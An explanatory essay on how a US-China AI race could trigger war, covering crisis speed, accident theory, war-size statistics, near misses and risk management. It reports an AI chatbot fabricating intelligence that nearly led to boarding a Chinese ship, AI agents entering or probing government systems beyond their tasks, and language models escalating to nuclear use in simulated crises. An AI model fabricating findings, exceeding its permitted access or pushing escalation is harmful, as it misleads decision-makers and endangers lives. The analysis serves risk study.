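Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time in a crisis. Retaliation and military plans are the steps most likely to accelerate, because they largely involve finding targets, moving forces and answering fire. Ten replies at two-day intervals take almost three weeks, which gives foreign ministers time to meet, but at two-hour intervals they take less than a day. Faster replies need not be larger, and a commander who knows exactly what the enemy hit might choose a smaller one, but other governments would still have little time to intervene.

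Decisions about alliances would speed up less, because cabinets and parliaments make them. But Kempkey and colleagues warn that a great power could become more deeply involved if it shared AI-enabled surveillance with a smaller partner. They also expect AI-generated disinformation to make crises harder to defuse. Before either government had established the facts, a fake video of sailors laughing at the drowning fishermen could make it politically impossible to accept compensation.

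Deliberate risk-taking requires giving the other side time to respond. Schelling's driver has to give the hitchhiker a few seconds to throw the gun away. Schelling writes that the driver could not use speed as a threat if the car were completely safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty. Forces that respond automatically could make a crisis more like that car. Leaders might then be more careful about taking the first step, but they would have less chance to change their minds afterward.

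AI could also slow a crisis down by checking an alarm against several kinds of data and giving officers a reason to wait. This would help only if military procedures let officers use the extra time to question the alarm. Rendall and colleagues report hopes that AGI would be less prone than people to the emotions and limits of judgement that lead to misperception. But they also cite Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI system built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

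### Normal accidents

In Schelling's account, governments accept the risk of an accident because they hope to gain from taking it. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents that everyone involved was trying to avoid. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve in the cooling system stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

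Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, attributes such disasters to the design of the system. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for patient-safety workers, says he considers complexity and tight coupling the most important features. In a complex system, no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will lead to. In a tightly coupled system, a process must finish within a certain time once it starts, so nobody can pause it to think. Where both features are present, Perrow expects a major accident sooner or later, which is what he means by "normal". Extra safeguards may not prevent it, since each one makes the system more complex. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

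The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear weapons. His abstract for *Limits of safety* gives three reasons why the organisations that manage them cannot be completely safe. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness, so they fail together. One failure quickly causes others. People in these organisations also have their own interests, which limit what they learn from accidents. Kempkey and colleagues retell one of his examples, from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The base had rushed its new missiles onto alert with no coded locks and only one working launch control centre. A single crew could physically launch them, though it did not have the authority.

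*A limit to safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that Sagan contrasts Perrow's pessimism with "high reliability theory". This theory holds that well-designed and well-managed organisations can operate even extremely hazardous technology very safely. Both schools can cite a near miss as evidence, because it may show either that luck kept a failure small or that safeguards worked. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what stopped each incident.

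### How far the theory fits states

Perrow's theory applies well to nuclear forces on alert, which combine complicated equipment with decisions that leaders may have to make in minutes. It applies much less well to ordinary diplomacy, because governments can usually wait. After the assassinations in Sarajevo, Austria-Hungary took 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum, and the European powers were loosely coupled during those weeks. The crisis then moved faster than diplomats could manage, and Britain was at war 12 days after the ultimatum.

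Unlike a valve, a government has intentions. It can see where a crisis is heading and decide to stop it, or it can use the crisis as a pretext for war. Perrow's theory can therefore help explain a war that nobody wanted, but not one started by a government that wants to fight before its rival grows stronger.

The security dilemma makes relations between states more dangerous than Perrow's systems in one respect, because one state's precautions can look like a threat to another. A government that moves its missiles out of their bases to protect them may alarm its rival, whereas adding a second safety valve to a reactor doesn't alarm the plant next door.

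Governments also choose how tightly to couple their forces. They can plan to fire as soon as their sensors indicate an attack, or to wait until they are certain. According to the theory, the main risk from AI is that governments may hand disputes they now settle over days to systems that react within minutes. The technology doesn't force them to do this, but each may feel safer if its own forces are faster than its rivals'.

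### How large wars become

Lewis Fry Richardson, who wrote the arms-race equations, also counted deadly conflicts by size. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) gives his figures for 1820 to 1945: 188 conflicts with roughly 1,000 deaths each, 63 with 10,000, 24 with 100,000, five with a million, and two, the world wars, with ten million. With each tenfold increase in deaths, the number of conflicts falls by less than a factor of five. War sizes therefore have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the largest wars are rare but account for most of the deaths.

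Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, checked Richardson's claim against 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, restating results he had first published in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He found that the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths were consistent with a power law. In a power law, multiplying the size of an event by ten always divides its probability by the same number. His fitted exponent is 1.53, give or take 0.07, and describes how common wars of exactly size x are. To get the chance that a war grows larger than x, one adds up all the sizes beyond it, which lowers the exponent by 1. For a war that has passed the threshold, the chance is

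P(size > x) = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

| Battle deaths | Chance that a war above the threshold passes this size | Range if the exponent is 0.07 higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 20–30% |
| 1 million | 7.2% | 5–10% |
| 10 million | 2.1% | 1.3–3.6% |

The median war in this distribution kills about 26,000 people in battle, but most of the danger comes from larger wars. If war sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with the same starting point and median, the chance of passing a given size would halve with every further 19,000 deaths. The chance of a war reaching a million battle deaths would then be about one in five million billion.

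Clauset also asked whether the relative peace since the Second World War shows that the risk of large wars has fallen. He simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long with as few large wars. The current pattern would have to continue for about another century before it could be distinguished from luck. Assuming the risk has not changed, he estimates a 43 per cent chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years. He argues only that the historical record cannot rule out an unchanged risk. A fall in the risk of war among European powers, for example, could be hidden by a rise elsewhere.

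These percentages are a poor forecast for a war between the United States and China. They apply only to wars that have already killed more than 7,000 people in battle, so they don't measure how often a collision leads to war. Clauset's data also include no war between two states with large nuclear arsenals, and such a war could kill millions of people in hours. The data do show that a war can exceed a million battle deaths without being an outlier.

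### Sandpiles

The physicist Per Bak and his colleagues used a sandpile to explain how small causes can have effects of very different sizes. Grains fall slowly onto a pile until it is steep enough for the sand to slide. Most slides are tiny, but a few carry away much of the slope. The grains are all alike, so the size of a slide depends on how close the surrounding sand already was to slipping, not on the size of the grain that started it. To predict a slide's size, an observer would need to know how steep the pile was at every point.

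*Modeling the Size of Wars* (Cederman, 2003) presents a computer model of states that behaves in a similar way. As described in Cederman's 2001 draft, the simulation begins with 900 small states on a square grid. A state attacks a neighbour if it has a bit more than twice the neighbour's forces at their shared border. After 500 rounds of conquest, 66 larger states remain, in a rough balance of power. A military innovation then spreads slowly from state to state, making each one that adopts it slightly readier to attack and more likely to win. One conquest can upset the balance around it and set off others.

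In one run of Cederman's model, most of the wars that followed were small, but two of the 21 he lists made up 70 per cent of all the fighting. He measures a war's size by how many pairs of states fought and for how long. The innovation made every adopting state about 10 per cent readier to attack, so whether a war stayed a skirmish or became huge depended on the position of the other states. Large wars became more common when Cederman made the innovation more powerful, so the size of a technological shift affects the overall danger in his model, even though nobody could predict the size of a particular war from what started it.

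An AI race could have the same effect as innovation in Cederman's model if it made attacking easier, though Fearon expects AI to favour defenders. The model is also much simpler than international politics, since its states either conquer or stay put and have no alliances. When Cederman experimented with adding defensive alliances, they calmed the system but also prevented large wars. He had to adjust the settings carefully to get a power law, and he admits that the states in his model go to war unrealistically often.

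### Other ways to get a power law

A power law doesn't prove that wars work like sandpiles. Cederman himself warns that other processes can produce a power law, so the explanation needs evidence of how wars spread.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, offer a different explanation. They calculated how much battle deaths rose or fell from one year to the next in wars from 1946 to 2008. In civil wars, where they have the most data, a tenfold increase was about as likely as a tenfold decrease. They found no significant difference in wars between states, but only 18 of those lasted long enough to include. Many of the yearly figures are a war's total deaths divided by its length, which may explain why deaths so often appear not to change.

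Wars that start out the same size can end up very different in size if their death tolls multiply from year to year. Suppose two wars each kill 1,000 people in their first year. If one grows tenfold in each of the next two years, it kills a total of 111,000 people. If the other shrinks to a tenth each year, it kills 1,110. Clauset and colleagues found that a model based on how civil wars' death tolls change each year could reproduce the range of those wars' sizes. With more intense fighting, the model could also reproduce the range for wars between states over two centuries. Models without escalation could not produce wars large enough to match the real ones.

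The two explanations suggest different ways to prevent a large war. If wars are like sandslides, governments should reduce tension before an incident occurs, because they may have little control afterwards. If wars grow by repeated multiplication, each round of fighting is another chance to stop. Both explanations could be true, but neither establishes how likely the first shot is. Clauset and colleagues count only conflicts in which people have died in battle, and most incidents between rival powers end before that point.

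### Wars among smaller powers

Great powers can also be drawn into fighting each other by a war that began elsewhere. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether such conflicts, including civil wars and proxy wars, are more important to catastrophic risk from AI than researchers have assumed. One of their two models follows a single conflict as it draws in great powers on opposing sides:

risk = rate of smaller conflicts × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

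The result makes more sense as the number of great-power wars to expect in a year, because the first term is the rate of smaller conflicts. They instead call it the probability of a great-power war given a smaller conflict.

They give no estimates for the four terms, so these figures are invented. Suppose there are 60 smaller conflicts a year and great powers take opposing sides in 10 per cent of them. Of those, 10 per cent come close to a direct clash, and governments defuse 99 per cent of the close calls. That gives 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.006 great-power wars a year, or a risk of about 6 per cent over ten years. If governments defused 98 per cent of the close calls, the ten-year risk would rise to about 11 per cent. When de-escalation almost always works, a small drop in its success rate can raise the risk of war as much as doubling the number of conflicts.

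The other model covers conflicts that worsen relations between great powers without drawing them directly into a fight. It multiplies both the usual rate of great-power crises and the chance that a crisis becomes a war by a number that is greater than 1 if smaller conflicts are destabilising.

Kempkey and colleagues use the two models to examine three pathways from a small conflict to a larger war. Proxy wars may escalate directly. Smaller conflicts may weaken trust and alliances, as when military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Smaller conflicts may also serve as testing grounds for military AI and so speed up an arms race. The paper's example of this is the war in Ukraine.

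The authors think AI is "somewhat likely" to make the proxy pathway more dangerous, but that "the expected size of the increase may be small". A great power that can deny its part in a proxy war may find it easier to avoid a direct clash, and AI might improve crisis management. The authors also give weight to the fact that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

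They attribute that record to crisis management that sometimes barely worked, not to a low level of danger. As evidence, they cite Huth's figures, the Malmstrom case, and the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms that American warning systems produced between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because staff who dismiss an alarm after checking it have not necessarily come close to war, and a failure to protect an ally doesn't mean that two great powers nearly fought.

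The absence of any escalation from a proxy war to a war between the superpowers isn't very reassuring either. Zero escalations in 50 proxy wars would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 6 per cent in each. The record also counts only wars between the superpowers. The paper describes Korea as the closest call, but American and Chinese troops fought each other there for more than two years. For a study of rivalry between the United States and China, that looks more like a proxy conflict that led to war between the rivals.

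Their best argument is that AI-enabled conflict could simultaneously weaken more than one of the things that helped contain Cold War crises. The superpowers had built channels of communication, and leaders had hours to decide. Patrons did not fully control their proxies, so they could distance themselves from what the proxies did. Both sides also understood which actions might bring nuclear retaliation.

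### Three incidents that ended without a war

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Relations were already terrible because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the alert. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might also have waited, so nobody knows how close this came to war.

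On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached Russian radar operators, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, officers tracking the rocket could see that it was not heading for Russia. Good relations with Washington probably helped too, since Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack.

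On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan. China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days, releasing them after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. The wording allowed American officials to deny that they had apologised for the collision, and Chinese officials to tell their public that the United States had. Neither side had to decide within minutes, and both wanted to protect their trade.

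Safeguards failed in both false alarms, as Perrow would expect, but other checks remained. The 2001 collision had little in common with a reactor accident. It is the closest of the three to the invented case of the cutter, and it shows how governments can settle even a deadly incident if they have time and find wording that both can accept. A similar collision during an AI race might be harder to settle if each side believed the other was about to gain a permanent lead and saw any apology as weakness.

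In a 2018 statement from the University of Colorado, Clauset accepts that human decisions are critical in particular events, but he thinks the international system limits their effect on the long-run pattern of war. Petrov's judgement may have mattered a great deal that night without making the next false alarm any less dangerous.

### Why near misses are a biased sample

A list of near misses contains only incidents that did not lead to war, so we cannot judge from it how dangerous such incidents are. If the Hainan collision had started a war, historians would instead count it, like the assassination in Sarajevo, among the causes of wars.

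The record of nuclear false alarms is biased in another way, because a general nuclear war might leave few people to study the alarm that caused it. Even without either bias, three peaceful outcomes would prove little. If each incident had a 10 per cent chance of war, all three would still end peacefully 73 per cent of the time.

UNIDIR compares confidence based on the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 to the confidence of a Thanksgiving turkey, which has more evidence each day that people will feed it, until they kill it. Schelling similarly writes that governments that create a crisis and get away with it have no more reason to feel safe than someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette.

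The bias can also make people exaggerate the danger. Writers tend to pick the most alarming incidents and leave out the routine alarms that officers dismissed. A fair estimate would start with all serious incidents and count how many led to war.

Comparing incidents that led to war with those that did not is easier for conventional conflicts, because people survive to record them. Wallace's study of arms races, for example, included disputes that ended peacefully as well as those that led to war. But he counted only disputes that had already become serious, which excludes most collisions and border incidents.

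## AI errors and AI agents as triggers

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an AI chatbot produced a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim circulated through the American military in an intelligence report, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

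### How the error travelled

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command had some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, and asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.

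The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board the ship. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence only shortly before the operation was due to begin. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

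The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Most people who use chatbots know that they sometimes make things up, so an officer who had seen the answer on the analyst's screen might have asked where it came from. But in the usual format, the answer looked like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as one. Combining sources could also have hidden the error. A conclusion that cites both public records and intercepted messages appears to have two independent sources, even if it rests on one mistaken inference.

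### What supports the story

Many news outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, whose reporters relied on people they did not name. Those people did not all vouch for the same things:

| Claim | Support in CNN's account |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources |
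| The intelligence report was "entirely false" | One source |
| It "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unknown |

Retellings differ on some details. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits the two quoted phrases to different people, while Israel National News credits both to the same person. The Indian Express also reports that the analyst fed the secret intelligence to the chatbot. In other versions the chatbot drew on government holdings, which would suggest it had access to classified data. This second difference matters for preventing a repeat, because an analyst who pastes secrets into a commercial product breaks different rules from one who trusts an approved tool too much.

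The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and is committed to verifying intelligence rigorously.

Members of Congress have treated the story as credible without adding evidence for it. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, get unrestricted access to the case. Their letter cites public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, also cited the near miss in a letter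 to President Trump. They want a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quoted Chinese analysts but included no statement from the Chinese government.

The military probably prepared an operation because of a false report, but the evidence about how close the two countries came to war is much weaker.

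### Would a boarding have led to war?

The United States had already made a similar mistake without AI. In the summer of 1993, American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemicals for making poison gas to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it. China denied the charge, and the ship waited in international waters for weeks while diplomats argued. Saudi inspectors, with American experts present, then searched it in the port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise. The affair left lasting resentment in China but did not lead to fighting.

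The *Yinhe* case suggests that "almost started a war" is too strong. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding in 2026 would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which is far short of war. A war would have required something else to go wrong, such as a firefight on deck that killed Chinese sailors, and then for both governments to keep retaliating.

The *Yinhe* crisis, however, left weeks for diplomacy before anyone searched the ship, and China agreed to the search. In 2026, American troops would have boarded before the two governments had discussed the matter, and they would have found no nuclear components. Washington would then have had to explain to a nuclear-armed rival why it had sent troops onto that country's ship, and the true explanation, that a chatbot had made a mistake, would have sounded like an excuse.

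Even a small chance of war would have made this a serious failure. If, for illustration, a boarding carried a hypothetical 1 per cent risk of a war that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives. The senators could therefore reasonably ask for an investigation without believing that war had been close.

### Where the race comes in

The case of the Chinese ship fits the end of Chin's pathway well, because one analyst's mistake about a cargo list could have grown into a clash between two great powers.

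The incident fits the earlier step, from race to tension, less well, because much of the tension did not come from the race. The United States was fighting Iran and had vowed to keep it from having nuclear weapons, so a ship supposedly carrying nuclear components to the region would have alarmed commanders whatever flag it flew. The incident also involved an AI malfunction, so a resulting war would have fitted a category in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

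The AI race contributes to such errors mainly through pressure to adopt AI quickly. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that the American military wants AI to speed up its decisions partly because it fears falling behind China and other rivals. The Pentagon responded to that fear in its January 2026 AI strategy by making rapid adoption a policy. The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Different parts of the government use different tools, and no single standard exists for checking their output. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI had put pressure on analysts to work faster, and one source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

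Here the haste of the race causes the accident itself, which is a second way for a race to lead to war. In the coastguard cutter example, the accident would have happened anyway, and the race makes governments respond to it more harshly.

Haste can cause mistaken military operations even if AI is at least as accurate as the analysts it helps. Suppose analysts write 100,000 reports a year, one in 10,000 contains an error serious enough to send forces against a rival, and checks stop 99 per cent of those errors before anyone acts. That leaves 0.1 mistaken operations a year, or one every ten years. If AI doubles the number of reports, and busier checkers stop only 98 per cent of the errors, there will be 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. Even if AI also halved the error rate, there would be 0.2 a year, twice the original number. These numbers are invented, but they show why a faster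 intelligence service needs better checks even when its tools are good.

The race with China probably made the analyst's mistake more likely by giving more workers AI tools and rewarding speed, but nobody can say by how much. The analyst might have used a chatbot even without the rivalry, since office workers everywhere use AI to save time, and no public evidence shows why this analyst used one.

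AI is not always the cause when intelligence fails. The senators' letter also cites an American strike in Minab, Iran, where an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The missile hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not share data. These are old problems that would remain without AI, though AI may let an army choose targets faster than people can catch such mistakes. Nobody caught the mistake in Minab in time, and the check that saved the Chinese ship came so late that it is hard to rely on such a check next time.

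That check worked because people went back to the underlying intelligence. A check by another AI system might have failed. If both systems had learned from similar data or searched the same records, they could have made the same error, and the second would have seemed to confirm the first. Sagan found the same problem with backup devices for nuclear weapons. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI analyst quoted by Global Times, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources, but this helps only if the sources are independent.

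### When an AI agent breaks in

In the case of the ship, people decided what to do with the AI's answer. But AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, for instance by running programs and using websites, so they can cause an incident that nobody decided on. In 2026 one company's agents entered or probed government systems, including the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

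An intrusion like this would be more dangerous between rivals. Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company gets into a Pentagon personnel system while looking for data to finish a task. At the time, the Chinese navy is holding an exercise near Taiwan. American investigators trace the intrusion to the company's servers. The company calls it an accident, and the Chinese government says it knew nothing about it.

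Both would say the same if Chinese intelligence had ordered the intrusion, so their denials would prove little. American officials would also remember that a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese officials would have similar reasons to doubt an American company that sells AI to the Pentagon. Under international law, a state is generally not responsible for what a private company does unless the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. But investigators can rarely tell from computer logs whether an official gave an order.

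The purpose of the intrusion would also be unclear. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a state that finds a foreign intruder in its networks often cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack, because both begin with breaking in. An AI agent adds a third possibility, that the intruder had no hostile purpose. A government might find this the hardest to believe, particularly if the agent had been persistent and skilful.

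Delay makes it harder to believe that the intrusion was an accident. If the company reports it before the victim notices, the report is evidence of good faith, since a spy would have kept quiet. Once investigators have found the intruder, the same explanation looks like a cover story. But a company may wait for innocent reasons, perhaps because its lawyers want to establish what happened first.

Deterrence also does little to prevent intrusions that nobody ordered. If the United States threatens to retaliate for Chinese attacks on its networks, the threat may restrain Chinese generals, but it cannot restrain an AI agent whose developers don't know what it is doing. At most, the threat gives the Chinese government a reason to supervise its AI companies more closely.

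Officials have mistaken private hackers for a foreign state before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks. Some officials suspected Iraq, which was reasonable given its motive and the timing. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been helping them. A government in a crisis would have similar reasons to blame its rival for an AI agent's mistake.

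Most intrusions do not bring countries close to war. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. American officials blamed China, but the United States did not respond with force. Governments put up with a lot of spying, partly because they do it themselves. An AI agent that entered a health portal by mistake would probably lead only to angry messages. The same agent in a missile-warning network during a crisis would be far more dangerous, because the government running the network might think its rival was trying to blind it before a first strike.

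### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also make a crisis worse by giving leaders bad advice. Researchers have tested this by asking language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play national leaders in simulated crises.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and five co-authors ran one of the first large tests in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They created eight fictional countries, and in each game copies of the same model ran all eight for 14 turns. On each turn, each copy chose from 27 actions, from opening negotiations to launching a nuclear attack, and another model described the results. Some games began peacefully, some with an invasion and some with a cyberattack. The researchers ran ten games of each scenario with each of five models.

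All five models escalated at times, even in games that began peacefully, and often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how such systems can fail than of how today's systems behave.

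Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the next move and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

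In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets. Attacks on the largest scale were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to a stronger response more often than to a concession. The simulation also included accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and at least one happened in 86 per cent of the games.

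GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a stated deadline approached. Fearon's declining state faces a similar deadline. If AI systems that advise governments shared this tendency, a government that asked about a rival's approaching breakthrough might get more aggressive advice than one that asked about a border dispute.

The 95 per cent figure does not measure the chance that an AI-advised government would use nuclear weapons. The games had no real consequences. Choosing a nuclear strike was as easy for the models as choosing a protest note, whereas a real order has to pass through people who may object. The models' training data also includes many novels and strategy papers about nuclear crises, which seldom describe routine, successful diplomacy. The 21 games involved only three models, all of which have newer successors.

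A larger difficulty is that no humans played the same game for comparison. People playing war games also take risks they might refuse in real life. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which Rivera's co-author Max Lamparth wrote with a separate group, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts responded in broadly similar ways, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Instructions to simulate pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' actions.

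That last result suggests one way governments might misuse such systems. An official could ask a model to play the Chinese leadership to see how Beijing would react to a boarding. If the model gives much the same answer whatever kind of leader it is told to play, the official will learn little about Beijing but may become more confident.

The experiments are good evidence that language models can escalate and that small changes in the setting alter what they do, but little can be inferred from them about how often this would happen in a real crisis, where people would still make the decision. No government is known to let a language model decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The more realistic worry, raised by the Chinese ship, is that officials in a hurry will accept a model's output.

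### What someone could have foreseen

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, analysts had long feared that AI working from poor or corrupted data could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation. A careful official in 2025 could therefore have listed an AI error in intelligence about a rival as a possible trigger, but could not have predicted the ship, month or analyst involved.

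A forecast that lists kinds of trigger deserves limited credit, because a long enough list will include whatever happens next. The list is useful only if it helps someone decide what to do, and some kinds of trigger are much easier to guard against than others. Governments can do little about an unknown assassin. But an intelligence report passes through an organisation before anyone acts on it, so commanders can insist on seeing the original evidence before they approve an operation against a nuclear-armed state. An AI company can likewise monitor its agents and report an intrusion at once.

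One of CNN's sources said that AI systems had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence services. If the inspectors general get the access the senators want, they could count the AI-assisted reports that contained serious errors and find out at what stage someone noticed. Their count would include mistakes that a supervisor corrected the same afternoon, which never become famous near misses. The inspectors still couldn't tell from it how likely a boarding is to end in war.

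## What standard risk management can and cannot do

Counting faulty intelligence reports and finding out who caught them is ordinary risk management, of the kind that hospitals and chemical plants practise every day. *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes the usual method. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates them against its own criteria, treats the ones it finds unacceptable and monitors the results. In the invented case of the coastguard cutter, either power's foreign ministry could try to apply these steps to the danger of war with the other.

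### The five steps, applied to a rivalry

Identifying the risk is fairly easy. ISO advises organisations to list risks whether or not they control the sources, so the ministry can list the race, the disputed waters and the lapsed officers' meetings. ISO also advises them to consider the biases and beliefs of the people involved, so an honest ministry would record that its own officials assume the rival is racing and that they may be wrong.

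Analysis is harder, because there is no model to test and nobody can stage a deadly collision at sea to see whether war follows. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify and suggests combining techniques, some of which may be qualitative. Kempkey and colleagues did this for wars among smaller powers. They rated the pathways to a great-power war using British intelligence analysts' terms for probability, in which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent. They warn that these ratings express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size. An analyst could be 90 per cent sure that AI makes a great-power war more likely and still think it raises the yearly risk only from 1 to 1.05 per cent.

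To evaluate a risk, an organisation compares it with a limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one badly damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. A government has good reason not to publish such a limit for war. If it announced that it would accept no more than a 0.1 per cent risk of war over an island, its rival would learn how little pressure is needed to make the government back down. ISO advises organisations to consult their stakeholders at every step, and defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it. The rival government fits this definition, but a ministry assessing the risk of war could not assume that its answers were honest.

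A secret limit would also be hard to apply, because ten peaceful years are weak evidence that the risk is below it.

ISO lists seven options for treating a risk. The ministry could leave the race, take on more risk for the sake of a possible gain, remove the source of the risk, make war less likely, make it less destructive, share the risk, or knowingly accept it. Some of these options fit war badly. For example, insurers generally refuse to share the risk, and allies who do share it can also spread the fighting. Hegseth's argument that moving too slowly is worse than "imperfect alignment" is an argument for taking more risk for a possible gain, at least when the risk is AI systems misbehaving.

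Leaving the race alone looks unattractive if only relative strength matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

security of state i = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the two states' capabilities, and ψ (psi) measures how intense the rivalry is. Suppose ψ is 1, both states have a capability of 10, and a year of racing adds 2 to a state's capability. If both race or both pause, each scores 0. If one pauses alone, it scores −2 and its rival scores 2. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, neither ends up more secure. The formula leaves out the danger of war, which is the risk the ministry is trying to manage. If racing added enough to that danger, pausing could be the better choice.

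Every other treatment also depends on how the rival responds, so the ministry has to redo its analysis after each measure it takes. ISO expects a treatment plan to name the people accountable for it, which is hard to do because responsibility is divided and Beijing makes many of the important decisions. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the chip controls, the Pentagon buys military AI, the State Department handles diplomacy and private companies build the models.

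Under the ISO guideline, an organisation should still record a risk and keep it under review if no treatment works well enough. This may be the guideline's most useful advice for this kind of danger. An entry with an official's name and a review date makes it harder for a government to neglect a problem that belongs to no single department.

### Is this a job for AI developers?

Chin concludes that the measures for this risk have more to do with managing relations between states than with developing and deploying AI. In his other pathways, someone can change the technology, for instance by limiting a biological design tool or making a data centre more efficient. Here the hazard comes from the race to build AI, so no change to a model removes it. The only general measure he lists for second-order risks is better evaluation of AI's effects in the real world. Evaluators who studied how people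 use a model would learn little about tension that comes from the effort to build it.

Developers can still affect the race. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, strengthened the argument in Washington for looser AI rules. A developer can decide when to release a model and how much to claim about it, though it cannot control how foreign officials interpret the release.

Stealing AI models narrows the gap between rival countries, so a company that guards its models well may help its own country keep a lead that the rival fears.

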